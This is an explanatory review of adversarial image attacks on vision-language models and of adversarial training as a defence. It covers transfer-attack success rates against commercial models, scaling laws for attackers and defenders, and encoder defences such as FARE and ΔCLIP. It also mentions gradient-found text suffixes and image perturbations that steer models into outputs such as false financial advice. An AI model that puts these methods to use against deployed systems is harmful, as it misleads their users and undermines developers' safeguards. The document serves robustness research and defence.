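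Not all the "frontier" models tested were large. Google's was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither was its maker's top model. One target known to be large was Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters. O-Attack succeeded on 83.2% of images against it and 88.3% against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, so fifty times the parameters and a newer generation of training together made a difference of five points. In another pair, the larger model did worse. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy misled the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on 53% of images and the 7-billion version on 72%, although the four transfer attacks in *On Success and Simplicity* had worked almost equally well on both sizes. A larger model may describe what it perceives more precisely, which would raise its similarity score when the perception is false.

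Nie and colleagues also tested the attack on the more recent GPT-5.5. It succeeded 64% of the time without extended reasoning, and more reasoning did not reliably lower the rate. They warn against treating results for one version as measurements of others in the same family, and the same caution applies to models released after their tests.

### How wrong the answers were

On the scale that Nie and colleagues gave their judge, scores of 0.5 to 0.7 mean the same subject with details missing, and scores of 0.3 to 0.5 mean only the same general theme. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted any score of at least 0.3 as a success. For the stronger version of their attack, which queries the target, they also reported results for stricter thresholds:

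| Model | At least 0.3 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 | At least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

Although the threshold is lenient, its results are close to human judgement. Three people read 300 answers to images from the version that sends no queries and, without knowing the judge's decisions, judged whether each answer matched the target picture. By majority vote, 77.7% matched, compared with 79.3% according to the judge, and the two agreed on 93.7% of the answers. Accidental matches are also rare. In the study by Nie and colleagues, the weakest older attack averaged 0.6% across the ten frontier models. The attacks usually convey the subject of the target picture but seldom its details.

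Many of the answers combine details from the original picture and the target picture. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, Claude described three sheep peering out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Several models described a toy fire engine, altered to resemble geese, as geese beside a brightly coloured dock. Seed 2.0 Lite described one image as distorted and glitched but still reported the boats from the target picture. Such answers can count as successful attacks even though the model has recognised part of the original or detected signs of tampering.

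The two studies also disagree about Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 8/255, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that no attack they tried succeeded on more than 5% of images, but O-Attack reached 40% at the same budget under a stricter threshold. Even the same method, M-Attack, scored 9% in one study and 42.8% in the other at 16/255. The researchers used different sets of encoders and different image pairs, and these choices evidently affect the results as much as the model does. Sampling error is also considerable, with only 100 image pairs per model. The no-query attack's 64% success rate against Claude has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 73%.

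Commercial services may also resize, compress or filter an image before the model receives it, which could destroy a delicate perturbation. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 altered images through the companies' web pages, and 92% succeeded. The average in their main test was 79%, so the selected images may have been unusually effective. Deliberately smoothing images by averaging neighbouring pixels helped more. It cut the success rate against GPT-5 from 94% to 56% on 50 images, but the attack had not been adjusted to survive smoothing.

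The changes at 16/255 can be visible, which further weakens the high rates there as evidence. Nie and colleagues amplified their perturbations and found recognisable outlines of the target objects. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, argue that at 16/255 and above the original photograph hardly matters, so the attack in effect generates a new image. A model that reports faint geese in such a picture is partly right. The 47.7% average at 8/255 is therefore better evidence of a gap between models and people than the 81.4% at 16/255.

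### More open models, stronger attacks

The main finding of Liu and colleagues is that attackers benefit from scale too. An attacker would like the perturbed image $x$ that minimises the expected loss over all the models it might meet, where a low loss means that a model sees the target $y$. Since nobody has access to all of them, the attacker uses $T$ open models as a sample and minimises the average:

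$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} L(f_i(x),\, y)$$

Optimising an image against $T$ open models has the same form as training a model on $T$ examples, with the image in place of the model's parameters and the open models in place of the data. With few models, the search finds quirks of those particular models, just as a network with too little data memorises it, but with more models it has to find patterns that they share. Liu and colleagues proved that, for a standard loss and under idealised conditions, the expected loss of the attacker's image exceeds the lowest possible value by about $D/(2T)$, where $D$ is the number of values in the image, so doubling the number of models halves the excess.

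The proof assumes that the open models and the target are independent draws from one population, which real models are not, so the researchers also measured the effect. They chose between 1 and 64 image classifiers, computed targeted perturbations at 8/255 and tried them on classifiers outside the group. The attack success rate followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

until it came close to 100%. Going from 4 models to 8 therefore adds as many points as going from 32 to 64. Perturbations computed on classifiers also misled three open vision-language models, and success again grew with the logarithm of $T$, though at very different speeds. The most resistant of the three was Phi-3-vision, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence against the view that more parameters bring more robustness.

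They then computed perturbations on 12 CLIP encoders and tried them on commercial models. An attack succeeded if the model's description mentioned the target, which was a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. The table below shows their results, averaged over the five targets, alongside those that Nie and colleagues obtained about two years later.

| Model | Study | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Liu and colleagues | 47% | 86% |
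| GPT-5.4 | Nie and colleagues | 52% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Liu and colleagues | 38% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nie and colleagues | 40% | 82% |

The attacks, targets and judging rules differ between rows, so small differences in the results aren't meaningful. The table can't show whether the models themselves became harder to attack, but it suggests that attackers kept up with any changes, and they did so with fewer encoders.

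Better attack methods have mattered more than extra encoders. Against six commercial models at a budget of 16/255, O-Attack succeeded on 60% of images with one encoder, while FOA-Attack succeeded on 46% with three. O-Attack's success rate rose to 81.4% with three encoders, and a fourth added less than a percentage point. The quality of the attack can also outweigh access to the target's weights. Zini and colleagues used a simple white-box attack on the encoder of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and at a budget of about 51/255 it steered the model to a chosen description for 25% of images. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's transfer attack achieved a 53% success rate on a model of the same name and size with less than a third of that budget, although they used a different rule to judge success.

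Every newly released open encoder gives attackers another model to use for computing perturbations, and improved attack methods work on closed models that have already shipped. The growth of the field therefore helps attackers as long as new models keep learning the same patterns as old ones. Liu and colleagues found an exception in adversarially trained classifiers, against which adding more ordinary models to the attack did not raise its success rate. The gradients of these classifiers emphasised quite different parts of an image from those of ordinary models, which suggests that the classifiers had stopped relying on many of the patterns that ordinary models share.

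## How robustness grows when classifiers are trained against attacks

The classifiers that resisted Liu and colleagues' larger transfer attacks had been adversarially trained. Robustness gained this way does not arise "on its own", but it may still depend heavily on scale, and researchers have measured how much. Most of them used CIFAR-10 because its photographs are only 32 × 32 pixels, small enough that a laboratory can do hundreds of training runs.

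### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, with the attacker's search placed inside the developer's:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the problem the attacker solves, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the attacked images. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of images with projected gradient descent, then trains the model on the attacked images as if they were normal training images.

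Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut for smooth functions, even though changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. For such functions, a small step that reduces the loss at the worst perturbation also reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not quite smooth, and the search finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

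The training attack has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues used a one-step attack with a large budget, their networks learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations it produced but had no robustness to a multi-step attack. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that could classify handwritten digits after ordinary training gave every digit the same label when trained against a strong attack. Larger networks learned the task, and their loss under attack kept falling as their size increased. Extra capacity helps because the boundary between two classes must stay some distance from every training image, which makes its shape more complicated.

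Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of normal test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack at 8/255. The same design with ordinary training classified 95.2% of normal images correctly. Perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained copy barely lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy, to 86.0%, but perturbations computed on another adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%. Adversarial training therefore removed most of the weaknesses shared with ordinary networks, but adversarially trained networks still shared weaknesses with one another.

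The attack also makes training require much more computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured this computation in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on an image. An ordinary training step counts as about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass that computes the gradients. With a ten-step attack, the total rises to 27.

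| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Run the model on the normal image to prepare the attack | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward and a backward pass | 20 |
| Run the model on the normal and the attacked image | 2 |
| Backward pass for both images, to update the weights | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Each backward pass in the attack costs only one unit because it computes gradients for the image and not for the weights. The last steps involve both versions of the image because the researchers used a loss called TRADES:

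$$L(f(x),\, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, KL measures how much two outputs differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part penalises wrong answers on normal images, and the second penalises any change in the output caused by the perturbation. A developer with a fixed budget who switches to this kind of training can run only a ninth as many steps for a model of the same size.

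### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of networks designed to resist attacks. For CIFAR-10 it uses a budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. These are some of its results:

| Year | Training | Normal images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
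| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | A much larger network, also with additional images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2024 network still led the table in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it in first place that June. Half of the 30-point gain since 2017 came in the first two years.

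At least one network outside the table has done slightly better. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% with a vision transformer. The network also classified 95.8% of normal images correctly, more than the ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard, so a network can be made robust without losing much accuracy on normal images if there are enough training images.

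More data has helped more than larger networks. In the 2020 study, the large network's robust accuracy was 65.9% with additional images and 57.1% without them, a difference of almost nine points. A network with about a seventh as many parameters reached 62.8% with the additional images, so the larger size added about three points. Wu and colleagues found a bigger gain from additional data. Under a somewhat weaker attack, their smaller transformer scored 56.9% after training on the original images alone and 73.8% when 90% of its training images were synthetic. Roughly tripling the number of parameters raised the AutoAttack score by only 0.9 points, and training the smaller model three times as long raised it by 1.2.

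These results agree with Schmidt and colleagues' theory that robustness requires many more examples. But when Carmon and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, the additional images did not make it more robust.

The scores are still only upper limits. Carmon and colleagues' network scored three points lower under AutoAttack than in their own test. RobustBench also lowers a score when someone finds a better attack on a particular network. A 2024 entry scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack adapted to it, and a 2021 entry dropped from 71.3% to 64.2%.

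### A formula for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more scale would eventually close the remaining gap, so they fitted a robustness scaling law, a formula that predicts robustness from model size, data or compute. They trained eight convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. With few exceptions, a network saw each image only once. Their main formula is

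$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data.

For perfectly realistic images, the fitted values are $A$ = 6.69, $\alpha$ = 0.24, $B$ = 9.89, $\beta$ = 0.23 and $E$ = 0.48. Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

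The quality of the synthetic images matters too. The researchers measured it by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images that is 0 when the two match. Their seven sets of images had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. To include quality, they replaced $B$ and $E$ with

$$B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28} \qquad\qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

Worse images therefore raise the loss that no amount of scale can remove. They also reduce the part of the loss that more data can remove, presumably because a network soon learns all it can from poor images. The formula accurately predicted results for two image sets left out of the fit, but it did not work well for the set with the worst images.

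A straight line then converts the loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} = 125.75 - 74.96 \times \text{loss}$$

A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau near 90%. The record network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. For this network, the formula predicts about 74% at an FID of 1.65, and the network scored 73.7%.

Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, and for these networks it is about $7{,}822 \times N \times D$. The record network needed about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. The fitted values give these predictions if developers divide their compute between parameters and images in the best way:

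| Training compute (operations) | Images as good as the best generator's | Perfectly realistic images |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10²⁷ | 82% | 87% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The plateau of 90% thus depends on better images than any of these generators produced. With the best generator in the study, robust accuracy would level off at about 84%. At the scale of the record network, perfect images would help about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute.

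All the rows below the first are extrapolations, and the plateau is uncertain. The researchers also fitted a more complex formula that allows for overfitting to poor images. It gives $E$ = 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to a plateau of 87% on the same straight line. A new kind of network or a better training method would also change the constants. Wu and colleagues' transformer already does slightly better than the record network.

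Making a network larger at a fixed compute budget can reduce its robustness. According to the formula, parameters and images should grow at about the same rate. The 2023 record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its compute budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the larger one.

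### How much compute is 10³⁰ operations?

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on this test would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. They equate this with running 25,000 Nvidia H100 or AMD MI300 chips for 3,000 years, which implies about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. An H100 can do at most about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ per second in the number format they assume, so the conversion is correct but optimistic. Real training runs rarely get more than about half of a chip's maximum speed, which would roughly double the time, although less precise number formats could shorten it again.

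Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use to train their largest models, so the estimate can't be compared exactly with the training runs of 2026. A million chips working at the same speed for 100 days would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations, less than 0.4% of the estimate, which is only for classifying tiny photographs into ten classes.

The figure of 10³⁰ operations also makes the problem look worse than the formula implies, because the curve is so flat near its plateau that a small change in the target accuracy greatly changes the compute required. With 10²⁷ operations, a thousandth as many, robust accuracy would be within about 1.5 points of what 10³⁰ would achieve. If 87% were good enough, image quality would be as much of an obstacle as the amount of compute.

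Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler formula. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, with or without a million synthetic images. They then took the best network at each level of compute and fitted

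$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} = 50.86 \times \text{compute}^{\,0.01}$$

The exponent is more informative than the constant, which depends on the unit of compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.023, so a network at 60% would rise to about 61.4%.

The two studies agree on how slow progress is, but this power law, unlike the other formula, has no plateau and would eventually predict more than 100%. Starting from the 2024 record, it would reach 90% at about 7 × 10²⁹ operations, close to the estimate of Bartoldson and colleagues. The match is partly luck, because the exponent is rounded to one significant figure. With an exponent of 0.014, the necessary increase in compute would fall from about 470 million times to 1.6 million times. The networks also covered only a hundredfold range of compute, and the formula explains about three quarters of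 the variation in the best results.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that network size mattered more when synthetic images were available, while the choice of loss and other training details mattered more without them. This would explain why size sometimes seems unimportant in adversarial training, since a larger network has little advantage when data are scarce.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

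A network that never exceeds 90% accuracy may still be as robust as the test allows, because some perturbations change what an image shows. To estimate how many do, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that their record network got wrong. Three team members and the vision-language model GPT-4 classified these images, and then the three people classified the original versions.

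On average, the people recognised about 64% of the attacked images, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 recognised 44%. Assuming people would have recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. The comparison with the plateau uses this figure.

People also misclassified some of the original images, so the attack did not cause all their errors. By these figures, perhaps a third would have occurred anyway. The researchers therefore used a stricter rule to decide which images no longer fit their labels. They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set, somewhat less than the tenth that people got wrong.

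Some invalid images had become unclear, but in 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, such as seeing a dog in an altered picture of a horse. The attack had added enough dog-like features to make that answer reasonable. A model that still answered "horse" would score better on the benchmark but respond less like a person.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%. The gap between them stays at about 17 points, so invalid images prevent both from reaching 100% but don't explain why the network does worse than people.

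The close match between the plateau and human performance may also be a coincidence. The alternative formula puts the plateau at 87%, and the human figure comes from three members of the research team. They saw perturbations computed against one particular network, and a different network would have produced a different set of unclear images. The share of invalid images probably also depends on resolution, because at 32 × 32 pixels an object has so few pixels that a perturbation of 8/255 can redraw much of it. The researchers leave open how common invalid images are among larger photographs.

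### Perturbations that influence people

Perturbations computed to fool image classifiers can also mislead people, even when the true class has not changed. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed altered photographs to 38 people. They computed the perturbations on ten classifiers at once, after adding to each a layer that blurred the edges of the image as the human eye does. The perturbation limit was 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough for people to notice the changes.

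Each photograph appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupted further visual processing. Participants then had just over two seconds to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To check that the perturbations did more than make the images unclear, the researchers also showed photographs with the perturbation turned upside down, which kept its strength and texture but moved it out of line with the object. The upside-down perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of two test classifiers' answers, whereas the upright ones misled the classifiers 57–89% of the time.

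Most participants were less accurate on the attacked images than in either control. The table shows how many.

| Images | Participants | Less accurate than on normal images | Less accurate than with the perturbation upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In a further test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they saw an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog", at a budget of 40/255, and had to choose between cat and dog. In all three groups of images, they chose the attacker's class significantly more than half the time, but only when they answered quickly. The perturbations must therefore have contained something dog-like that people could perceive, which fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations carry real information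 about the target class.

With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original objects. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain may use its many feedback connections to correct a first impression, in which case people are more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable to perturbations designed for the whole visual system, but nobody knows how to compute those perturbations.

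Later research weakens the idea that extra time always protects people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in which small perturbations of high-resolution photographs misled people more easily when the attacked network had been adversarially trained. People could fail to find the right category even with extra time. They also cite Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), who found that subtle manipulations influence both human and machine perception. A robust network responds less to patterns that people cannot see, so an attacker has to change the patterns that people use. As networks improve, the perturbations that mislead them should become more visible to people and more likely to mislead people too.

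"Human-level robustness" is more usefully defined as recognising every attacked image that people with enough time still recognise than as perfect accuracy within a fixed perturbation budget, which people don't achieve either. Equal worst-case accuracy doesn't work as a definition because nobody can measure it for people. The comparison on valid CIFAR-10 images comes closest to the more useful definition. By that measure, the 2024 record network was about 17 points short of human level, while an ordinarily trained network is much further away, since AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero.

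### Attack and defence in language models

Adversarial training has a similar relationship with scale in language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, a far wider range than the CIFAR-10 networks covered. They turned each model into a classifier for tasks such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review was positive, then attacked it by adding a short string of meaningless text to each input. Their main attack uses the model's gradients to choose the string, much as projected gradient descent uses them to choose changes to pixels.

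Without adversarial training, the effect of size was uneven. On film reviews, the attack succeeded against almost 100% of inputs for the smallest Pythia model and fewer than 20% for the largest. When classifying spam, models became more vulnerable to the attack as they grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. When models had to judge which of two words was longer, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 models gave similarly mixed results. In a separate test of whether chat models refuse harmful requests, larger models were consistently more robust, but these models had already had safety training.

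An early summary of the study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), reported "little to no benefit" from scale without explicit defences. The final version reports that size often helped the Pythia models, but it still finds no reliable improvement from scale.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, the researchers computed 200 new attacked inputs, added them to a collection and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and normal inputs. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further training brought the rate below 5% for all model sizes. Accuracy on normal inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

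Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example took more compute to produce and train on, so they needed more compute overall. A larger model that started out more robust kept its advantage during training but did not increase it. The main benefit of size was therefore that a larger model learned more from each example, which matters most when attacked examples are hard to collect.

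To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs for a success rate of 2% on spam after different amounts of adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, the relationship is roughly

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, doubling the defender's compute would force the attacker to use only 1.4 times as much. Since $s$ was below 1 for every size, the attacker gains whenever both sides double their compute.

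The absolute amounts of compute also matter, because the developer does adversarial training once but the attacker needs compute for every input. Before adversarial training, an attack on a Pythia spam filter succeeded half the time using a millionth of the compute of the model's original training. Adversarial training that used ten times as much compute as that single attack reduced the success rate to below 10%. A spammer who needs thousands of successful messages would soon use more compute than the developer used for adversarial training, but an attacker who needs only one success, as in many cases of agent hijacking, might not.

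Larger models usually took more compute to attack than smaller ones given the same relative amount of adversarial training. If this trend continued far beyond the sizes tested, attacking a model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This projection comes from simple classification tasks, and it assumes that the attacker keeps using methods like those in training. When Howe and colleagues moved the attack string from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones often lost much of theirs. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

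## What adversarial training achieves in vision-language models

Adversarial training can also make vision-language models much more robust to perturbations, but so far it has worked only when the vision encoder itself is trained this way. Briefly retraining an existing encoder on attacked images takes little compute but gives limited protection. Training a new encoder on attacked images from the start gives much more. Training the whole model on attacked images helps a little if the encoder is already robust and does harm if it isn't.

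### Retraining an existing encoder

Models like LLaVA keep their CLIP encoder fixed, so a developer can swap in a robust encoder without retraining anything else, as long as it produces nearly the same vectors for normal images. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, designed a method called FARE for this purpose. It starts from a copy of CLIP and minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{CLIP}}(x)\|_2^2$$

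where $\phi$ is the encoder in training and $\phi_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original. For each image, a ten-step attack looks for the perturbation that moves the encoder's output furthest from the original CLIP's output for the normal image. Training then pulls the output back. The method needs no labels, and its two passes through ImageNet take about 0.2% of the compute that CLIP's own training took.

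An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet photographs with the names of their classes. This damages CLIP's knowledge of other subjects more than FARE does. On 13 other datasets, CLIP's average accuracy on normal images fell from 73.1% to 61.1% after FARE training at 4/255, and to 54.2% after TeCoA training at the same setting. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, point out that training with class names works better on the classes it covers, while training like FARE's works better on new ones. They report better results from an encoder that combines the two.

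FARE is effective against attacks that try to make a model produce particular words. Schlarmann and colleagues ran a 10,000-step attack to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as false financial advice. With perturbations of up to 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded against the ordinary encoder and none succeeded against a FARE encoder trained on perturbations of the same size.

### Training on attacked images from the start

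FARE's training set of 1.3 million photographs is tiny compared with the web data that CLIP learned from. The AdvXL encoders of 2024 went through adversarial training on web-scale collections of images and captions, and then on ImageNet. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) built these encoders into LLaVA in *Robust-LLaVA*, after checking whether a single matrix could translate each encoder's vectors into CLIP's without losing robustness. The AdvXL encoders passed, but encoders trained only on attacked ImageNet images had robust accuracy below 60% on every dataset at a budget of just 1/255.

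Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained their own encoder, ΔCLIP, in a similar way but without the ImageNet stage, as described in *Double Visual Defense*. An attacker perturbs each training image so that it matches the wrong captions, and the image encoder must still learn the right match. The text encoder, already trained on normal data, stays fixed.

The researchers then trained the whole vision-language model to predict the right next word of an answer even when they had perturbed the image to make it predict a wrong one. They call the model with only the robust encoder ΔLLaVA and the model with both kinds of training Δ²LLaVA.

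### How the models compare

Researchers usually score captions with CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh proposed in 2015. It compares the model's caption with several that people wrote for the same image, by counting the runs of one to four words that they share. Runs that appear in the captions of many images, such as "in the", get little weight, while rarer ones, such as "red tractor", get more. For runs of $n$ words, the score is the average cosine similarity between the weighted counts:

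$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g_n(c)\cdot g_n(s_j)}{\|g_n(c)\|\,\|g_n(s_j)\|}$$

Here $c$ is the model's caption, $s_1$ to $s_m$ are the human captions, and $g_n$ lists the weighted counts. The final score averages the results for the four lengths. Researchers conventionally scale it so that a perfect match would score 1,000, which means a CIDEr point is not a percentage point. Good models score only about 120 on the COCO photographs.

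Wang and colleagues tested all the models below in the same way, using white-box attacks. Each cell gives the score on normal images, then under attack at 4/255, then at 8/255. The first two rows are CIDEr scores and the last two are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | LLaVA | LLaVA with FARE, trained at 4/255 | ΔLLaVA | Δ²LLaVA, whole model trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | 121.7 → 4.4 → 2.6 | 106.8 → 52.8 → 30.4 | 120.1 → 100.1 → 76.4 | 108.6 → 95.4 → 81.3 |
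| Captions (Flickr30k) | 78.8 → 2.3 → 1.1 | 62.6 → 30.0 → 16.4 | 80.0 → 62.2 → 44.6 | 66.0 → 57.0 → 45.0 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 71.5 → 0.3 → 0.0 | 66.4 → 30.5 → 20.7 | 74.8 → 59.6 → 41.1 | 69.5 → 61.0 → 52.4 |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 37.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 26.2 → 10.2 → 4.2 | 42.7 → 29.8 → 17.7 | 38.2 → 32.4 → 22.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Training the whole model as well helps mainly at the larger budget, where it adds 11 points on general questions, but it lowers scores on normal images by 5 points.

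*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports a starker difference at 4/255, with average scores of 1.0 for LLaVA, 20.1 for the FARE version and 61.5 for Δ²LLaVA. These averages mix two CIDEr scores with two percentages, so they have no clear unit. The FARE encoder had trained at only 2/255, against 8/255 for Δ²LLaVA. The scores also match those from two earlier studies that attacked different random samples of images.

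In the table above, which uses the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, the same average is 30.9 for FARE and 61.5 for Δ²LLaVA. Δ²LLaVA's average is still about twice as high, but better adversarial training may not account for all of the difference, because ΔCLIP is a larger encoder than FARE's and takes images of 336 × 336 pixels rather than 224 × 224.

### What matters in the encoder's training

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They retrained FARE at 336 × 336 pixels and compared it with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder of the same size trained on attacked web images and captions without the later ImageNet stage. All the models below use LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter language model.

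The attack, at 8/255, was stronger than a single run of gradient search because it used several correct answers as starting points, then attacked the images on which the model had not yet failed again with more precise arithmetic. Caption scores are averages over two datasets, and question scores over four.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions: normal → attacked | Questions: normal → attacked |
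|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 100.3 → 1.1 | 54.5% → 0.0% |
| FARE | Brief, on ImageNet | 87.6 → 13.0 | 48.5% → 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54.3 → 7.3 | 36.6% → 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | Web images and captions, then ImageNet | 82.9 → 32.9 | 44.6% → 21.3% |
| AdvXL-G | The same, with a larger encoder | 85.7 → 34.4 | 45.8% → 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web images and captions | 96.1 → 41.6 | 51.9% → 25.9% |
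| AdvXLCLIP-L | The same, then the rest of the model | 92.1 → 43.5 | 49.4% → 30.2% |

Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by 28 CIDEr points on captioning and 11.7 percentage points on question answering, and it also did better on normal images. The researchers attribute the gap to FARE's requirement that the encoder stay close to CLIP, which limits how much it can change. But AdvXLCLIP-L also trained on far more attacked images, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

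Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial training on images with captions matters more than scale alone. Their main evidence is the poor result for ViT-B/16, which was trained on ImageNet without captions. This encoder is also smaller and was trained on much less data, so its result is weak evidence about captions in particular. The AdvXL encoders are better evidence. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are both larger than AdvXLCLIP-L but did worse, so their size did not make up for a final stage of training on ImageNet, a narrower dataset.

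Size helped when the kind of training stayed the same. AdvXLCLIP-H is about twice as large as AdvXLCLIP-L and scored 44.2 on attacked captions, less than 3 points higher than the smaller model. It almost matched CLIP on normal captions. As on CIFAR-10, the amount and variety of attacked data mattered more than size.

### Why training the whole model can fail

In two studies, training a finished model on attacked images did not make up for an ordinary encoder. When Malik and colleagues did this to LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder, the average caption score on normal images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. The model also became easier to attack, with its COCO score under a single gradient attack at 4/255 falling from 12.9 to 4.1. Under the stronger attack, the score was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall further. Wang and colleagues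 report that the same kind of training made an ordinary LLaVA collapse completely.

This is probably because the encoder's output no longer contains the information needed to answer correctly. Training the language model to say "panda" when it receives dog-like vectors teaches it to rely less on the encoder or to guess from the question, which also makes its answers to normal images worse. Mądry and colleagues' small digit classifiers had failed in a similar way.

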